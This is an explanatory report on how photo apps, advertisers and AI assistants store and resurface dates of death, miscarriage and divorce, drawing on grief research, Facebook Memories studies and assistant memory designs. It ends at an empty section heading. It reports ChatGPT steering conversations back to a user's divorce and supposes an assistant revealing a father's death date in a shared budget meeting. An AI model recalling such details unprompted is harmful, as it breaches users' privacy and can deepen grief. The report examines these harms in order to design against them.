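# How AI Assistants, Photo Apps and Advertisers Handle Dates of Loss

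## Dates of loss and the systems that remember them

Photo apps, online advertisers and AI assistants all store information about the people who use them, and some of it concerns a death, a lost pregnancy or the end of a marriage. Software can then bring the loss up again, on the day itself or at some other moment that nobody chose. Facebook's Memories feature put an old hunting photograph at the top of the feed of Jeremy, a father in Louisiana, 18 years after the death of his own father, who was in the picture, as Lustig, Konrad and Brubaker (2022), in *Designing for the Bittersweet*, report. Advertisers went on showing baby goods to the journalist Gillian Brockell after the stillbirth of her son in 2018. ChatGPT kept steering unrelated conversations back to the marriage of Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah who had mentioned his divorce while planning a summer trip, according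 to Harrison Dupré, in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*

A sensitive date is one tied to a loss or other painful event, such as a death, a miscarriage, a due date that passed without a birth, or a divorce. Dates deserve separate attention because software handles them more easily than any other part of a loss. They recur every year, whether or not anyone has told the system what happened.

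### Kinds of sensitive date

Some sensitive dates are fixed, such as the day someone died or a court ended a marriage. A fixed date can also have a happy meaning. *Middle Range Theory of Traumatic Childbirth* describes mothers for whom the anniversary of a frightening birth is also the child's birthday. A system that stores the date only as "birthday" has no record of what else the day means to these mothers.

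Other dates mark an expected event that never happened. In *Approaching the due date of a miscarried baby*, her story for the charity Tommy's, Tina Nandha recalls miscarrying on 28 January 2016. The baby had been due on 22 August, the date she had planned her life around. By then she was 18 weeks into another pregnancy, but the week before the due date was still "hell for us". On the day itself, the family prayed at their temple and bought a hydrangea for the garden. No public record marks such a date, and friends may never have heard it, but a pregnancy app, a calendar or a shop's gift registry can store it for years.

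Public days such as Mother's Day can also hurt some people, though they please most others. A writer for Penguin (2023) had expected the due date of her lost pregnancy to be difficult, but Mother's Day, less than three months after her first miscarriage, caught her off guard. A shop that emails its whole mailing list that day can cause pain without knowing anything about its customers. A private date can also fall on a public one. In Monash Lens' *Mother’s Day*, a woman named Lyndal says that the first Mother's Day after her loss fell on her due date, and that she went away and switched off her phone. The Miscarriage Association's *When Mother’s Day feels difficult after pregnancy loss* (2026) suggests silencing notifications, lighting a candle or writing to the baby as ways to get through the day.

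### The anniversary reaction

Clinicians call the return of grief around a date of loss an anniversary reaction. Pitman, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating risk of self-harm and suicide on anniversaries after bereavement*, define it as a psychological, bodily or behavioural response, conscious or not, to a specific date. One explanation is that the date revives thoughts of the dead person, which bring yearning and distress.

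The response often begins before the day. Chow's study of bereaved Chinese people in Hong Kong, *Anticipatory Anniversary Effects and Bereavement*, found effects as the anniversary approached, instead of at the anniversary, where earlier writers had described them. The mothers in the childbirth research described dread that built over weeks and months, and a fragile time afterwards. For some people, the response isn't confined to a clear period of the year. In *A qualitative analysis of loss-related memories after cancer loss*, half of the participants with a prolonged grief disorder (grief that stays intense and disabling long after the death) named times of day or year as triggers, compared with 31% of those without one. One participant saw every day as the anniversary of some step in the dead person's treatment.

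These are people's own accounts of their grief. National registers allow a stricter test because they record the exact day of death for a whole population. *Suicide Around the Anniversary of a Parent's Death in Sweden* (Grotta, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers 7,694 people who lost a parent between 1991 and 2015, when they were aged 18 to 65, and later died by suicide, including deaths of undetermined intent, which made up about a quarter of the total. The study uses a case-crossover design, which compares each person only with themselves. For someone who died on Monday 8 March 2010, the comparison days are the other Mondays of that March. If anniversaries made no difference, the day of death would fall on or near an anniversary no more often than the comparison days do. A family tendency to depression cannot explain a difference, because a person has the same genes and childhood on all five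 Mondays.

Among women who had lost a parent, the odds of suicide were 1.67 times as high from the anniversary of the death to two days after it as at other times (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.62). The increase was larger in the first five years after the death. Among men, the odds were lower on the anniversary and the day before, at 0.57 times the usual level (0.36 to 0.92). Grotta and colleagues speculate that rituals on the day, or extra company around it, may protect people.

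The counts behind these ratios are small. Sixteen of the 7,694 people, eight women and eight men, died on the anniversary itself, compared with about 21 if deaths had been spread evenly over the year. The team also ran 29 models for each sex, one for each window of days, so a striking result in one window could have arisen by chance.

A Danish register study by Pitman and colleagues found no rise in self-harm and suicide around death anniversaries or the dead person's birthdays in the first five years after a bereavement. For people who had lost someone to suicide, the rate around these dates was the same as at other times (a ratio of 1.00). For those who had lost someone to another cause, the ratio was 1.04, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.08. The study could have missed a rise like the one found in Sweden, because its windows ran for six weeks on either side of each date and its models pooled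 women with men. A rise of the Swedish size, confined to three days, would lift the average over twelve weeks by only about 2%, too little for the Danish study to detect.

Who died also seems to matter. In *All-cause mortality around the anniversary of a sibling's death*, Rogne, Grotta and colleagues (2025) applied the case-crossover design to 12,789 Swedes who had lost a sibling and later died of any cause. They found no overall rise in deaths around the anniversary, but men who had lost the sibling before the age of 50 died more often in the 12 days up to and including it (odds ratio 1.40). Women died less often on the anniversary, though this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Rogne and colleagues contrast these findings with an earlier Swedish study of bereaved parents by Rostila and colleagues, in which mothers had a higher risk of death in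 the week of the anniversary of their child's death and fathers had a lower one. The conference abstract *Suicidal Behaviours Around Bereavement Anniversaries* counts five studies of suicidal behaviour around these dates, and all but the Danish one report an increase.

Anniversaries are probably dangerous for a small number of people, more often women, but the effect seems too brief and uneven to show up reliably in national death figures. Registers also miss the more common experience of a bad week that doesn't lead to a hospital stay or death. None of these studies measured whether people had received a reminder on the day, so they can't show whether a notification makes the reaction worse or better.

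### How each system remembers

A photo app stores a time stamp and often a location with each picture, and uses face recognition to group the pictures of one person. Facebook's On This Day feature selects a post that the user made on the same day in an earlier year and shows it at the top of the feed. Google Photos uses locations and faces to assemble themed albums. Designers call it resurfacing when a system shows people their own past content without their asking. None of these steps records that a person in a picture has died, so the system can show a bereaved user pictures of that person even when every component works as intended. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) recalls one such case from a decade ago, when Facebook made Eric Meyer an unrequested "Year in Review" with smiling pictures of his daughter, who had recently died.

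An advertiser may never hold the date. Advertising software infers a life stage, such as "expecting a baby", from searches, page views and purchases, and chooses products to suit it. Lustig and colleagues list the same traces among the inputs to recommender systems, the broader class of software that uses people's past behaviour to select and rank what to show them. They also point out that such traces mostly record what people like. Software can log a purchase of prenatal vitamins, for example, but no new record appears when someone stops buying them. Lustig and colleagues were writing about recommender systems in general, not advertising, but it is plausible that advertising profiles also pick up signs of a pregnancy much more easily than signs that it has ended.

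An assistant is a conversational AI system built on a large language model, which generates text in response to the text it receives. The model itself carries nothing about a user from one conversation to the next. Companies add that ability around it, and Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe the usual method:

1. Software extracts facts about the user from the conversation. ChatGPT may do this at each turn, Claude at the end of a session.
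2. It stores each fact as a short piece of ordinary text, for instance "User's mother died on 3 March 2025".
3. When the user begins a new session, it places the stored text in the model's input, together with the new question.

Pulipaka and colleagues write the stored memories as a set *M* = {*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ} and the user's new question as *q*. The model receives the prompt *p* = [*M* ‖ *q*], where ‖ joins two texts, and generates its answer from all of *p*. In the simplest arrangement, which they say many products use, *M* contains everything in the store, so the sentence about the mother's death is part of the input even when the question is about a spreadsheet. If the input also includes today's date, the model has all the information it needs to identify an anniversary.

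The developer Simon Willison, drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, says ChatGPT also keeps a detailed summary of past conversations, which it updates often and inserts into every new chat. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a more cautious design for mental health support. Its assistant can forget facts as well as record them, an allowlist screens out incidental remarks before storage, and the store separates the latest fact on each topic from older ones. This separation matters for grief because the store could hold both "user is pregnant" and "user miscarried" from the same spring, each true when it was recorded.

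Users do not always decide what an assistant remembers. According to Axios, ChatGPT's first memory feature worked like a notebook for things the user wanted kept, and OpenAI made it more automatic in 2025. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined 12,112 stored memories from 766 users. Most were mundane preferences or facts about work, but some held medical details or signs of financial distress, and ChatGPT had often written them automatically. When OpenAI announced the feature in February 2024, it told Axios that it had steered ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user explicitly asked, so users may have requested some of the medical entries Garimella found. AI companies also want their tools to draw on material such as search histories and social media feeds, according to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026),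 so an assistant could come to hold a date that its user never typed into it.

### Care and intrusion

The philosopher Avishai Margalit argues in *The Ethics of Memory* (2002) that caring about people involves remembering them. He begins with the public anger at an army officer who could not recall the name of a soldier who had died under his command. The anger makes sense if entirely forgetting someone shows that you have stopped caring about them. Margalit limits the obligation to remember to "thick" relations, such as those between relatives, friends and members of a community with a shared past, and holds that strangers owe one another only decent treatment.

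Some bereaved parents describe something similar in Healthtalk's *Moving on while keeping memories of the baby alive*. They say that after a few months their friends and family no longer mentioned the baby, and they put the silence down to embarrassment, fear of upsetting them, or forgetting. Users of companion apps, which are assistants designed to act as a friend or partner, can also take a machine's recall as a sign of care. One user quoted in *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) said that when the character remembers unprompted, "It feels like he is a real person". But Margalit argues only that caring requires memory, so the fact that something remembers doesn't prove that it cares.

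Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed a theory of intrusion in 2004. She argued that privacy is breached when information moves against the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, and she called respect for those norms contextual integrity. The norms cover who sends and receives the information, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is passed on. A patient who tells a doctor about a miscarriage expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but the doctor would breach the patient's privacy by telling her employer the same fact.

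Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her write to her manager, explaining that her father died on 3 March and that she needs a week's leave. On 3 March the next year, she asks the assistant to correct a budget while sharing her screen with six colleagues, and its answer begins with a kind sentence about the first anniversary of her father's death. Margalit would expect a friend to remember the day, and perhaps none of the woman's friends did. But the sentence is a breach of privacy by Nissenbaum's standard, because she gave the date for a leave request and the assistant revealed it in a budget meeting.

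Contextual integrity is harder to apply when no coworkers can see the reminder, because it is mainly a theory of information passing from one party to another, and a reminder on a private screen goes back to the person who supplied it. Pulipaka and colleagues accordingly treat irrelevant recall as a different problem from a breach of contextual integrity. Guo and colleagues apply the theory more broadly, though they use it as a guide and do not claim to test it. In their view, telling an AI companion something once does not give it unlimited permission to use that information later. One of their interviewees had deliberately started a new conversation and did not want an earlier personal problem brought into the new task. If that expectation is reasonable, each conversation can be its own context, and a reminder can intrude even when nobody else sees it.

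## When a reminder helps and when it hurts

The most direct evidence on when a reminder comforts people and when it hurts them comes from an interview study by Lustig and colleagues. In 2019 they interviewed 20 Facebook users in the United States about a post that the Memories feature had brought back, in most cases within the previous 48 hours.

### Twenty people and what they felt

Facebook showed a short survey to people who had seen a Memory in the past day. Respondents described the post and said whether it had made them feel good, bad, both or nothing. From those who left an email address, the researchers chose people who had been through a death, a divorce or a similar upheaval, and interviewed each of them for about an hour. Fourteen had felt both good and bad, five good and one bad. The answers vary with what had happened to the person:

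| Loss or event | People | Good | Good and bad | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a relative, friend or pet | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Divorce or breakup | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Serious illness, their own or a relative's | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Estrangement from family | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difficult living situation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five people who felt simply good had lost someone to death, but the numbers are so small that this is only a hint. Nobody in the group was interviewed about a lost pregnancy, so applying the findings to miscarriage means extrapolating from other losses.

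The one-word answers also leave out a lot. Jeremy, the Louisiana father who saw the old hunting photograph, answered "good". He had been having a hard time with his son that day, and he took the picture as a sign from his own father to keep going. He also cried over it as he went to sleep.

Lustig and colleagues call posts like this "bittersweet", a word their interviewees used. They treat bitterness and sweetness as two separate scales, so a post can score high on both. A post usually becomes bittersweet only later, when the person knows something they didn't know when they made it. In eight of the 20 cases, the post predated the loss by at least a year, so software that examined only the post would have found no sign of the loss.

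Later events can change how a memory feels, for better or worse. Stella came across her old posts about chronic pain and was struck by how much better she now felt. Psychologists call this a redemption sequence, in which a person retells a bad experience as something they overcame. Cass saw a vacation picture with her ex-husband after learning that he had cheated on her. This is a contamination sequence, in which later knowledge spoils a good memory.

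Interviewees generally did not want to see former partners or estranged relatives again, often because hurt or betrayal had tainted the memories. The posts people permanently deleted were usually about an ex, and nobody mentioned deleting one about someone who had died. Some parents, though, kept pictures of an ex to show their children one day. The researchers had set out to find ways to detect sensitive posts and keep them from appearing, but they gave up that aim when it became clear that most interviewees wanted to keep seeing them.

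### The day, the setting and the apparent motive

People were much more likely to welcome a reminder if they had expected it. Most opened Facebook to see what their friends were doing, with no plan to think about the past, and many said they would rather not find a sensitive Memory at the top of the feed. But on birthdays, death anniversaries and holidays, people often wanted to see the person who had died, and expected to. Dana watches a memorial video of her grandfather every year and cries. She would prefer not to see him at other times, because he would not have wanted the family to be sad all year round.

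Other people use the same knowledge of the calendar to stay away. Mark's wife had died by suicide, and on the anniversary he checked his direct messages and left. One of Anna's friends, whose son died in September, avoids Facebook for that whole month. Both groups can prepare for a date they know, but not for most On This Day pictures. A photograph from an ordinary afternoon in July comes back in July, even if the person in it died in November.

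Still, some reminders mean more because they are unexpected. Jeremy had not gone looking for the picture of his father, and it would probably have meant less to him if he had. A rule that limited reminders of the dead to anniversaries would have spared Dana some pain, but it would also have deprived Jeremy of something he valued.

The timing of a reminder also mattered. People usually looked at Facebook on their phones in the morning, and Cass said that seeing her ex-husband's picture over breakfast could make her sad for the day. Susan saw a reminder of her late mother while at work and "was distracted the whole time". Others said that a lull at work or a wait in a parked car was a bad time to see one. Beth, who has depression and anxiety, thought that a reminder during an episode would be much worse than the same reminder on a normal day.

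People also reacted to what they thought the system was trying to convey, a habit that Lustig and colleagues call affective sense-making. Many interviewees believed that Facebook picked posts to make them happy, so they read a cheerful tone into neutral wording. Mark described briefly enjoying a picture of a forgotten outing before it became "a reminder that your wife died a year ago". Nic, who studied web design, saw a picture of a board game with relatives they no longer spoke to, and reasoned that the software had chosen it because the evening had been happy.

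The same kind of guesswork could make people more forgiving. Eunice saw the last picture of her father-in-law with her grandson, but she didn't blame Facebook because she couldn't see how it would know. This tolerance depends on believing that the system has no record of the death, so it may not extend to an assistant that has the death stored in its memory. That is conjecture, since nobody in the study was using such an assistant, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that people would be as forgiving of assistants as they were of photo apps.

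These findings come from volunteers in one country, mostly in the South and Midwest, who were still using Facebook, so the people whom reminders hurt most are probably missing. Hannah, whose sister had died of cancer, had a friend who deleted her account and opened a new one because she could not bear the constant reminders of her husband. The friend would not have seen a survey at the top of her old account's feed. The researchers also chose interviewees based on their losses, so 14 in 20 is not an estimate of how often Memories are bittersweet in general. One of the three authors, Artie Konrad, worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, which helped with recruitment. According to the paper, the University of Colorado Boulder ran the study separately, and Meta did not help collect or analyze the data.

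### Experiments on looking back

Interviews can't show how people would have felt without the reminder. Several field experiments give better evidence of this by having people record their experiences and sending the records back to them later, a practice researchers call technology-mediated reflection.

*Echoes from the past* (Isaacs, Konrad and colleagues, 2013) describes Echo, a smartphone app for recording experiences and reflecting on them later. Participants recorded three experiences a day for a month and wrote about earlier ones when they returned to them, about 53 times each on average. Their well-being improved, and when they looked back on bad events, they used more positive words and more words of acceptance. *Technology-Mediated Memory* (Konrad, Isaacs and Whittaker, 2016) reports that Echo again improved well-being in a month-long deployment with 64 users, and that the benefit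 lasted. It also reports that users described events more positively when first recording them, because they expected to read the entries again. People who post family pictures on Facebook have rarely prepared them to be seen again after someone in them has died.

A larger experiment was less encouraging. In *Technology and Reflection*, Konrad, Tucker and colleagues (2016) tested whether the benefit depends on a person's mood when the memory arrives. Each of the 128 people who completed the study wrote down 15 good and 15 bad experiences from the past year. For the next 30 days, they received three text messages a day prompting them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. Sometimes the app, MoodAdaptor, then showed them one of their own memories and prompted them to write two or three sentences about how they now felt about it, then rate their mood again. The researchers randomly divided participants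 into four groups, which saw either good or bad memories while in either a good or a bad mood.

Mood fell by an average of 0.53 points when people in a good mood received a bad memory, and rose by 0.75 points when people in a bad mood received a good one. When mood and memory matched, the changes were 0.10 and 0.04 points, neither statistically significant. A good mood tends to fade by itself, but people in a good mood who read a happy memory showed no significant change, so the bad memory very likely caused the drop in the other group.

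The average change was about half a point on a nine-point scale. Cohen's *d*, calculated here as the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, was 1.01 for the drop and 1.15 for the rise. Researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large, but a value near 1 here means that the change was consistent from person to person.

Three well-being questionnaires, filled in before and after the month, showed no significant change in any group. Painful reminders are often defended with the claim that they hurt at first and help later. The idea comes from research on emotional writing, in which people write repeatedly about a trauma, feel worse immediately afterwards and do better in the long run. Lustig and colleagues apply it to resurfaced posts and cite the MoodAdaptor study in support, but that study found only the initial drop, not the later gain. Konrad and his co-authors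 suggest two reasons. Participants reflected only about nine times each, compared with 53 in the Echo study, and they may already have done much of the useful thinking when they first wrote the memories down.

A Facebook Memory doesn't require the user to write anything. If the benefit comes from putting an experience into words, a picture that someone scrolls past may cause the dip in mood without the benefit.

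The type of experience matters too. *What Does All This Data Mean for My Future Mood?* (Hollis, Konrad and colleagues, 2017) compared people who used Echo to record and revisit good experiences with people who used it for bad ones. Over time, happiness rose and rumination, the habit of repeatedly going over distressing events, fell in the first group but not in the second. Recording and revisiting extremely negative events, which presumably include many bereavements, lowered well-being.

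None of the four experiments was designed to study grief. Konrad is an author of all four, as well as of the interview study. Together, the experiments make it plausible that regular, deliberate reflection on mostly ordinary experiences does people some good. They offer much less support for showing someone an unrequested picture of a person they have lost.

### People who ruminate

Forgetting usually makes the past less painful. Konrad and colleagues note in a review of earlier research that the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones, and that people recall about twice as many good memories as bad. People who ruminate seem to benefit less, because they keep returning to events that others would let go. Lustig and colleagues suggest software that prevents forgetting could have a similar effect. A photo app could also give someone who ruminates about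 a death something new to dwell on, at a time they did not choose.

Happy pictures are not necessarily safe for depressed people either. In the MoodAdaptor experiment, people who read good memories in a low mood felt a little better, but they used more negative emotion words when writing about those memories than people in a good mood did (1.90% of their text, compared with 1.16%). The researchers call this effect of a low mood on a good memory kill-joy thinking. If the same thing happens in grief, a depressed person who keeps seeing a cheerful photograph of their mother could come to remember the day it shows more sadly.

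Some of the people Lustig and colleagues interviewed thought an anxiety or personality disorder made them react more strongly than others would. Such disorders are associated with rumination. Earlier research that the paper cites similarly found that nostalgia turns more bitter for people who worry habitually.

Konrad, Isaacs and Whittaker argue, however, that a detailed record can interrupt rumination by helping people see what went wrong and what to do about it. Someone who keeps reliving a bad speech might learn from the record that they had skipped breakfast. This seems reasonable for a speech, but a death usually leaves nothing to fix, and a detailed record of someone's last weeks could just as easily make the family dwell on what they should have done differently.

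*Looking back at Facebook content and the positive impact upon wellbeing* (Good, Sambhanthan and Panjganj, 2013) reports a small survey of 135 Facebook users about what helped when they felt low. People with a history of mental health problems rated looking back at photos others had posted at 3.45 out of 5, against 2.91 for everyone else, with a similar gap for old wall posts (3.30 against 2.91). The respondents were largely friends of the researchers and friends of those friends, and they were judging the effect on themselves. More importantly, they had chosen to look. People who go to old photos for comfort can pick the album and close it again, so unrequested reminders could still be harder on the same people.

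None of these studies compared the effects of unrequested reminders on people who ruminate and people who don't. The higher risk is an inference from how rumination and memory work, supported by a handful of interviews.

### Condolence letters

Doctors in France tested something close to the assumption that a reminder can do little harm if it is kind enough. *Impact of the condolence letter on the experience of bereaved families* (Kentish-Barnes, Chevret and Azoulay, 2016) explained the reasoning before the test. Families of patients who die in intensive care often feel abandoned afterwards. They want to ask the staff questions, but very few do. A condolence letter could recognize their pain and their bond with the team, and offer further information if they needed it.

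The trial, published in 2017, enrolled 242 close relatives of patients who had died in 22 French intensive care units. It randomly assigned 123 of them to receive a handwritten letter from the doctor and nurse in charge at the time of the death, and 119 to receive no letter. Assessors did not know which group each relative was in. The main outcome was an anxiety and depression score after one month, measured on a 0-to-42 questionnaire where higher is worse.

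| Outcome | Letter | No letter | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median anxiety and depression score, 1 month | 16 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Symptoms of depression, 1 month | 56.0% | 42.4% | 0.05 |
| Median anxiety and depression score, 6 months | 13 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Symptoms of depression, 6 months | 36.6% | 24.7% | 0.05 |
| Symptoms of post-traumatic stress, 6 months | 52.4% | 37.1% | 0.03 |

The letter did not help at one month, and at six months the relatives assigned to it were doing worse. Median scores fell in both groups between those points, so the letter may have slowed recovery more than it set people back. The evidence that it did no good is stronger than the evidence of harm, because the harmful differences appeared in secondary outcomes, some of borderline statistical significance, and more than a fifth of the relatives had dropped out by the six-month interview. Even so, every difference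 in the table favored the relatives who were not assigned a letter.

It is unclear why a kind letter would do this. It may have reminded people of the hospital just as they were beginning to think of other things. It may also have raised questions that a letter could not answer, even though it offered more information.

Other trials suggest that support for these families can work when it goes beyond a letter. The Bottom Line's *Effect of a condolence letter on grief symptoms among relatives*, a critical appraisal of the French trial, cites two earlier trials in which better communication during end-of-life care eased relatives' grief symptoms. Willis and Guo (2022), in *Three-step support strategy reduces prolonged grief in relatives*, summarize a later randomized trial of a three-step support program. Six months after the death, relatives in the program had significantly less grief than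 the control group, and fewer symptoms of anxiety and post-traumatic stress. But the systematic review *Bereavement interventions to support informal caregivers in the intensive care unit* reports a mixture of negative and non-significant results for grief and mental state across three trials, two of which combined several kinds of support.

The results of the letter trial apply to software only in a limited way. The relatives had just been through a death in intensive care, while a Facebook user may be looking at someone who died long ago. The relatives received a single letter, openly about the death, from two people who had been there. A photo app shows the user's own picture, usually without detecting that anyone has died, and it may do so every year. The trial's last assessment was at six months, before any of the families had reached the first anniversary. We therefore can't infer from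 the trial how large an effect an app's reminder has on a date of loss, or even whether it helps or hurts. But the results do undermine the idea that a developer can skip testing because the message is gentle and well meant.

### After the reminder

Many of the people in the Facebook study responded to a reminder by sharing it with others who had known the person. Jeremy contacted his sister, found that she had seen the same Memory, and talked with her about how much they missed their father. Dana sent a screenshot of a dead friend's post to the friend's son, knowing that she would see him soon and could check how he was. Beth shared a video of her murdered friend in a group chat that dated from the funeral planning. She kept it off her public page because she did not want to make a spectacle of it.

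In these cases the comfort came from other people, and the software only provided an occasion for it. The difference between the single letter and the three-step program fits that reading, although the two trials differed in too many ways to prove it. If so, the same reminder would be riskier for someone with nobody to call. Neither the interviews nor the experiments tested this, and it may matter most for users of companion apps who have few other people to talk to.

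Three things are better guides to how a reminder will feel than the happiness of the original moment: whether the person expected the reminder or went looking for it, what state they were in, and whether they could do something with it afterwards. A cheerful vacation picture hurt Cass, for example, while a picture of a dead father encouraged Jeremy. The evidence on expectation comes only from the interviews, while the evidence on mood also includes a randomized experiment.

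Hannah reacted differently to Facebook reminders for two dates within a week of each other. She had already planned to post a picture on the anniversary of her sister's death, and she was glad that Facebook offered her an old one, which saved her from writing something new. A picture from the week before the death, when her sister was failing, prompted her to write, "Thanks Facebook for reminding me of this sad week." She shared that picture too, so a system that counts shares as approval would have recorded both reminders as successes.

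## How photo and social media apps choose which past posts to show

Facebook's software counted a share as approval, at least in 2016. Two of the company's engineers, Paluri and Aziz (2016), wrote in *Engineering for nostalgia* that Facebook could show more memories to someone who had shared many before. By that rule, Hannah's share of the picture from her sister's last week would have counted in favor of showing her more reminders.

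An app gathers candidate posts or photos, removes some by rule and ranks the rest by predicted interest. It then adds a title, music or decoration to the ones it selects and delivers them at a particular time. Sharing affects only one of these steps, but a death can disrupt any of them, usually because the app has no record of the death.

### From the archive to the screen

Facebook's On This Day gathers posts by calendar date, while Apple's Photos app also gathers pictures by person and place. Apple's technical brief *Photos* (2019) describes a "knowledge graph", a map of the people, places and events in a user's life that the phone builds from the user's data. The phone estimates how close two people are from the number of photos, the relationships entered in Contacts and the frequency of messages. It takes birthdays from Contacts and Calendar. When someone important to the user has a birthday,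 the app gives priority to pictures of that person from past events.

Apple lists no signal that indicates a person has died. If a woman texted her mother every day for ten years, her phone contains strong evidence that her mother is important to her, and her mother's birthday stays in Contacts until she deletes it. The phone may therefore mark the birthday even if her mother died a few months earlier. Some bereaved people would welcome that, but the phone would do the same for people who dread the day.

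Rules then remove some candidates. Facebook's filters dropped memories involving exes or people the user had blocked, and any memory the user had already dismissed. Dismissing one picture of a dead friend removes only that picture, so others can still appear. Some rules are meant only to reduce clutter. One of Apple's curated views leaves out blurry photos and pictures of documents, which could include the last snapshot of a grandfather or a photo of a letter in his handwriting.

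Facebook ranked the remaining memories with a machine-learning model trained on people's responses to earlier ones. Its inputs included the user's age, country, and past shares and dismissals, along with the type and age of the post. Facebook also used image recognition to identify what was in the picture, such as a cat, a beach or the Eiffel Tower. The model learned continuously, but just after a death, nearly all the behavior it had learned from predated the loss. It could adjust only after the person had seen painful pictures and dismissed them.

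Apple's app promotes photos that the user has edited, shared or marked as favorites, actions the company calls "strong indicators" of importance. Relatives preparing for a funeral may do all of these things with pictures of the person who has died, so those pictures could rise in the ranking during the first weeks of grief.

The apps then package the chosen photos, often as a slideshow with a cover picture and a title. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Montage, Memories, Machine*, calls Apple's one-to-two-minute slideshows "automated narrative montages". Scenes that are popular among iPhone users influence the choice of cover picture, according to Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy*. Google has tested AI-written titles, such as "A desert adventure", with a cactus emoji, and "Desert exploring with Ellie" for a trip to Joshua Tree, according to Gizmodo's *Google Photos has a new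 way to view your memories* (2023). If Ellie has since died, the second title is still accurate, but its tone is badly wrong.

Finally, the app shows the chosen posts to the user. Facebook did this in the feed, on a separate page and through notifications, which 155 million people had signed up for by early 2016, according to Business Insider's *How Facebook decides which memories to show you*. Google Photos places Memories at the top of its main screen, and more than half a billion people were using them each month by 2023, according to Im's *A new, scrapbook-like Memories view in Google Photos*. If the selection process hurt one in a thousand of those users, it would hurt half a million people a month.

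### Eric Meyer's Year in Review

Eric Meyer, a web designer and writer in Ohio, lost his daughter Rebecca to brain cancer on her sixth birthday, in June 2014. That December, Facebook offered Year in Review, an app that loaded people's most popular photos from the past 12 months into an album they could edit and share. Meyer did not make one because of the year he'd had, but he still saw other people's albums in his feed. Nearly all carried Facebook's ready-made caption, which began "It's been a great year!" and thanked friends for their part in it.

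Meyer (2014) recounts in *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty* that he had avoided the app, but on 24 December an advertisement for it appeared in his feed with a picture already filled in. The advertisement read "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" and showed Rebecca's face.

The festive design made this worse. Monica Guzman, a columnist for the journalism magazine CJR, describes the advertisements as framed in confetti. Meyer's advertisement kept returning with different party backgrounds, "as if celebrating a death". With that heading and those decorations, Facebook presented a picture of his dead daughter as a highlight of his year, though even a plain photograph of Rebecca might have hurt him. A drop-down menu let him hide the advertisement, but he thought many people would not know about it.

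Other users had similar experiences. KSL's *Facebook's 'Year in Review' brings up tragic events* quotes a post by a parent who saw the "great year" caption with a picture of a son who had died in November at 15 months. A news report in the AI Incident Database mentions a dead dog and a man whose album featured his house on fire.

Jonathan Gheller, the product manager for Year in Review, emailed Meyer an apology before the story reached the newspapers. He told the Washington Post that the app had been "awesome for a lot of people" but had brought Meyer "grief rather than joy", as Shalby (2014) reports in *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'*. He promised to do better, though Quartz's *The problem with Facebook's "Year in Review"* notes that he gave no specifics. Facebook replaced the line about a great year with "See you next year!", which removed the most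 jarring claim but did not change how the app chose pictures.

Meyer proposed that Facebook not fill in a picture until it was sure the user wanted to see pictures from that year. He also proposed that it ask people whether they wanted a preview and, if they said no, whether to offer one again later or never. He doubted that software could reliably detect who wanted to look back, and neither proposal requires it to. The question itself can remind someone of a terrible year, but it is much easier to dismiss than a photograph of a dead child.

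The post drew more than 630,000 page views in eight days, by Guzman's count, and many readers blamed callous young programmers. Meyer disagreed. In *Well, That Escalated Quickly* (2014), he apologized to Gheller's team for the attention he had brought them and argued that web design rarely takes worst cases into account. He spoke with Facebook's design and content teams the following spring. By December, in *A "Year in Review" Review* (2015), he judged the new edition "a lot more respectful and careful".

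### Why a tragedy can look like a highlight

Year in Review chose pictures by their popularity. Meyer pointed out that a program can't easily tell whether a picture has many likes "because it's hilarious, astounding, or heartbreaking". People who click "like" under news of a death usually mean to show sympathy. ThinkUp, a service that reported on people's social media use, made the same mistake when it named Meyer's link to Rebecca's obituary as his most popular, with a cheerful note along the lines of "people loved what you had to say!"

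Suppose a woman posts 200 pictures in a year, two of them about her father's death. Both get more than 100 likes, as do 10 of the others. Pictures about the death then make up one in six of her pictures with more than 100 likes, but only one in a hundred of all her pictures.

Likes can help software find happy posts only if happy posts are more likely than tragic ones to receive many of them, so that

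P(many likes | happy) / P(many likes | tragic) > 1.

In the example, the ratio is about 0.05. Most of the woman's popular pictures are still happy, but a picture with many likes is more likely to be about the death. Nobody appears to have published the real figures for Facebook, which would vary between users. But an app that picks the year's most popular picture is likely to find the tragedy much more often than one that picks at random.

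Other signals in Facebook's own research are similarly ambiguous. Artie Konrad, the Meta researcher who later co-wrote the interview study, reported in *Facebook memories* (Konrad, 2017) that users especially enjoyed family pictures, above all those of children, which he called "memory gold". He also found that memories containing words like "miss" were more likely to be shared than those about food. His example was the friendly "miss your face", but people also write "miss" about the dead. A ranking system based on these findings would favor a picture of a child with a caption about missing her, whether she had left for college or died.

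A click doesn't reliably show whether someone wanted to see a photograph, since people may open one because they love it, because it upsets them, or because they want to hide it.

The text of comments carries more information. One reader of Meyer's post suggested excluding any picture with words such as "sorry" or "condolences" in at least a tenth of its comments. That would probably catch many death announcements, but it would miss a picture from the dead person's birthday the year before, because the comments would be about things like the cake.

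An old photograph is the hardest case because its pixels, date, caption and likes stay the same after a death or separation, so a program can't detect the loss from them. Konrad gave a milder example, a well-liked post about the first day of a job that the person has since left. He accepted that good memories that had turned bad could always get past Facebook's filters, however well the filters recognized unpleasant posts.

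Even with better image recognition, an app can't tell from an old photo whether someone in it has since died or separated from the user. It could look for signs of this in newer posts, messages or changes in relationship status. But to protect people from reminders this way, a company would have to find out about more deaths and separations, including some that users had never told it about.

### What the filters detect

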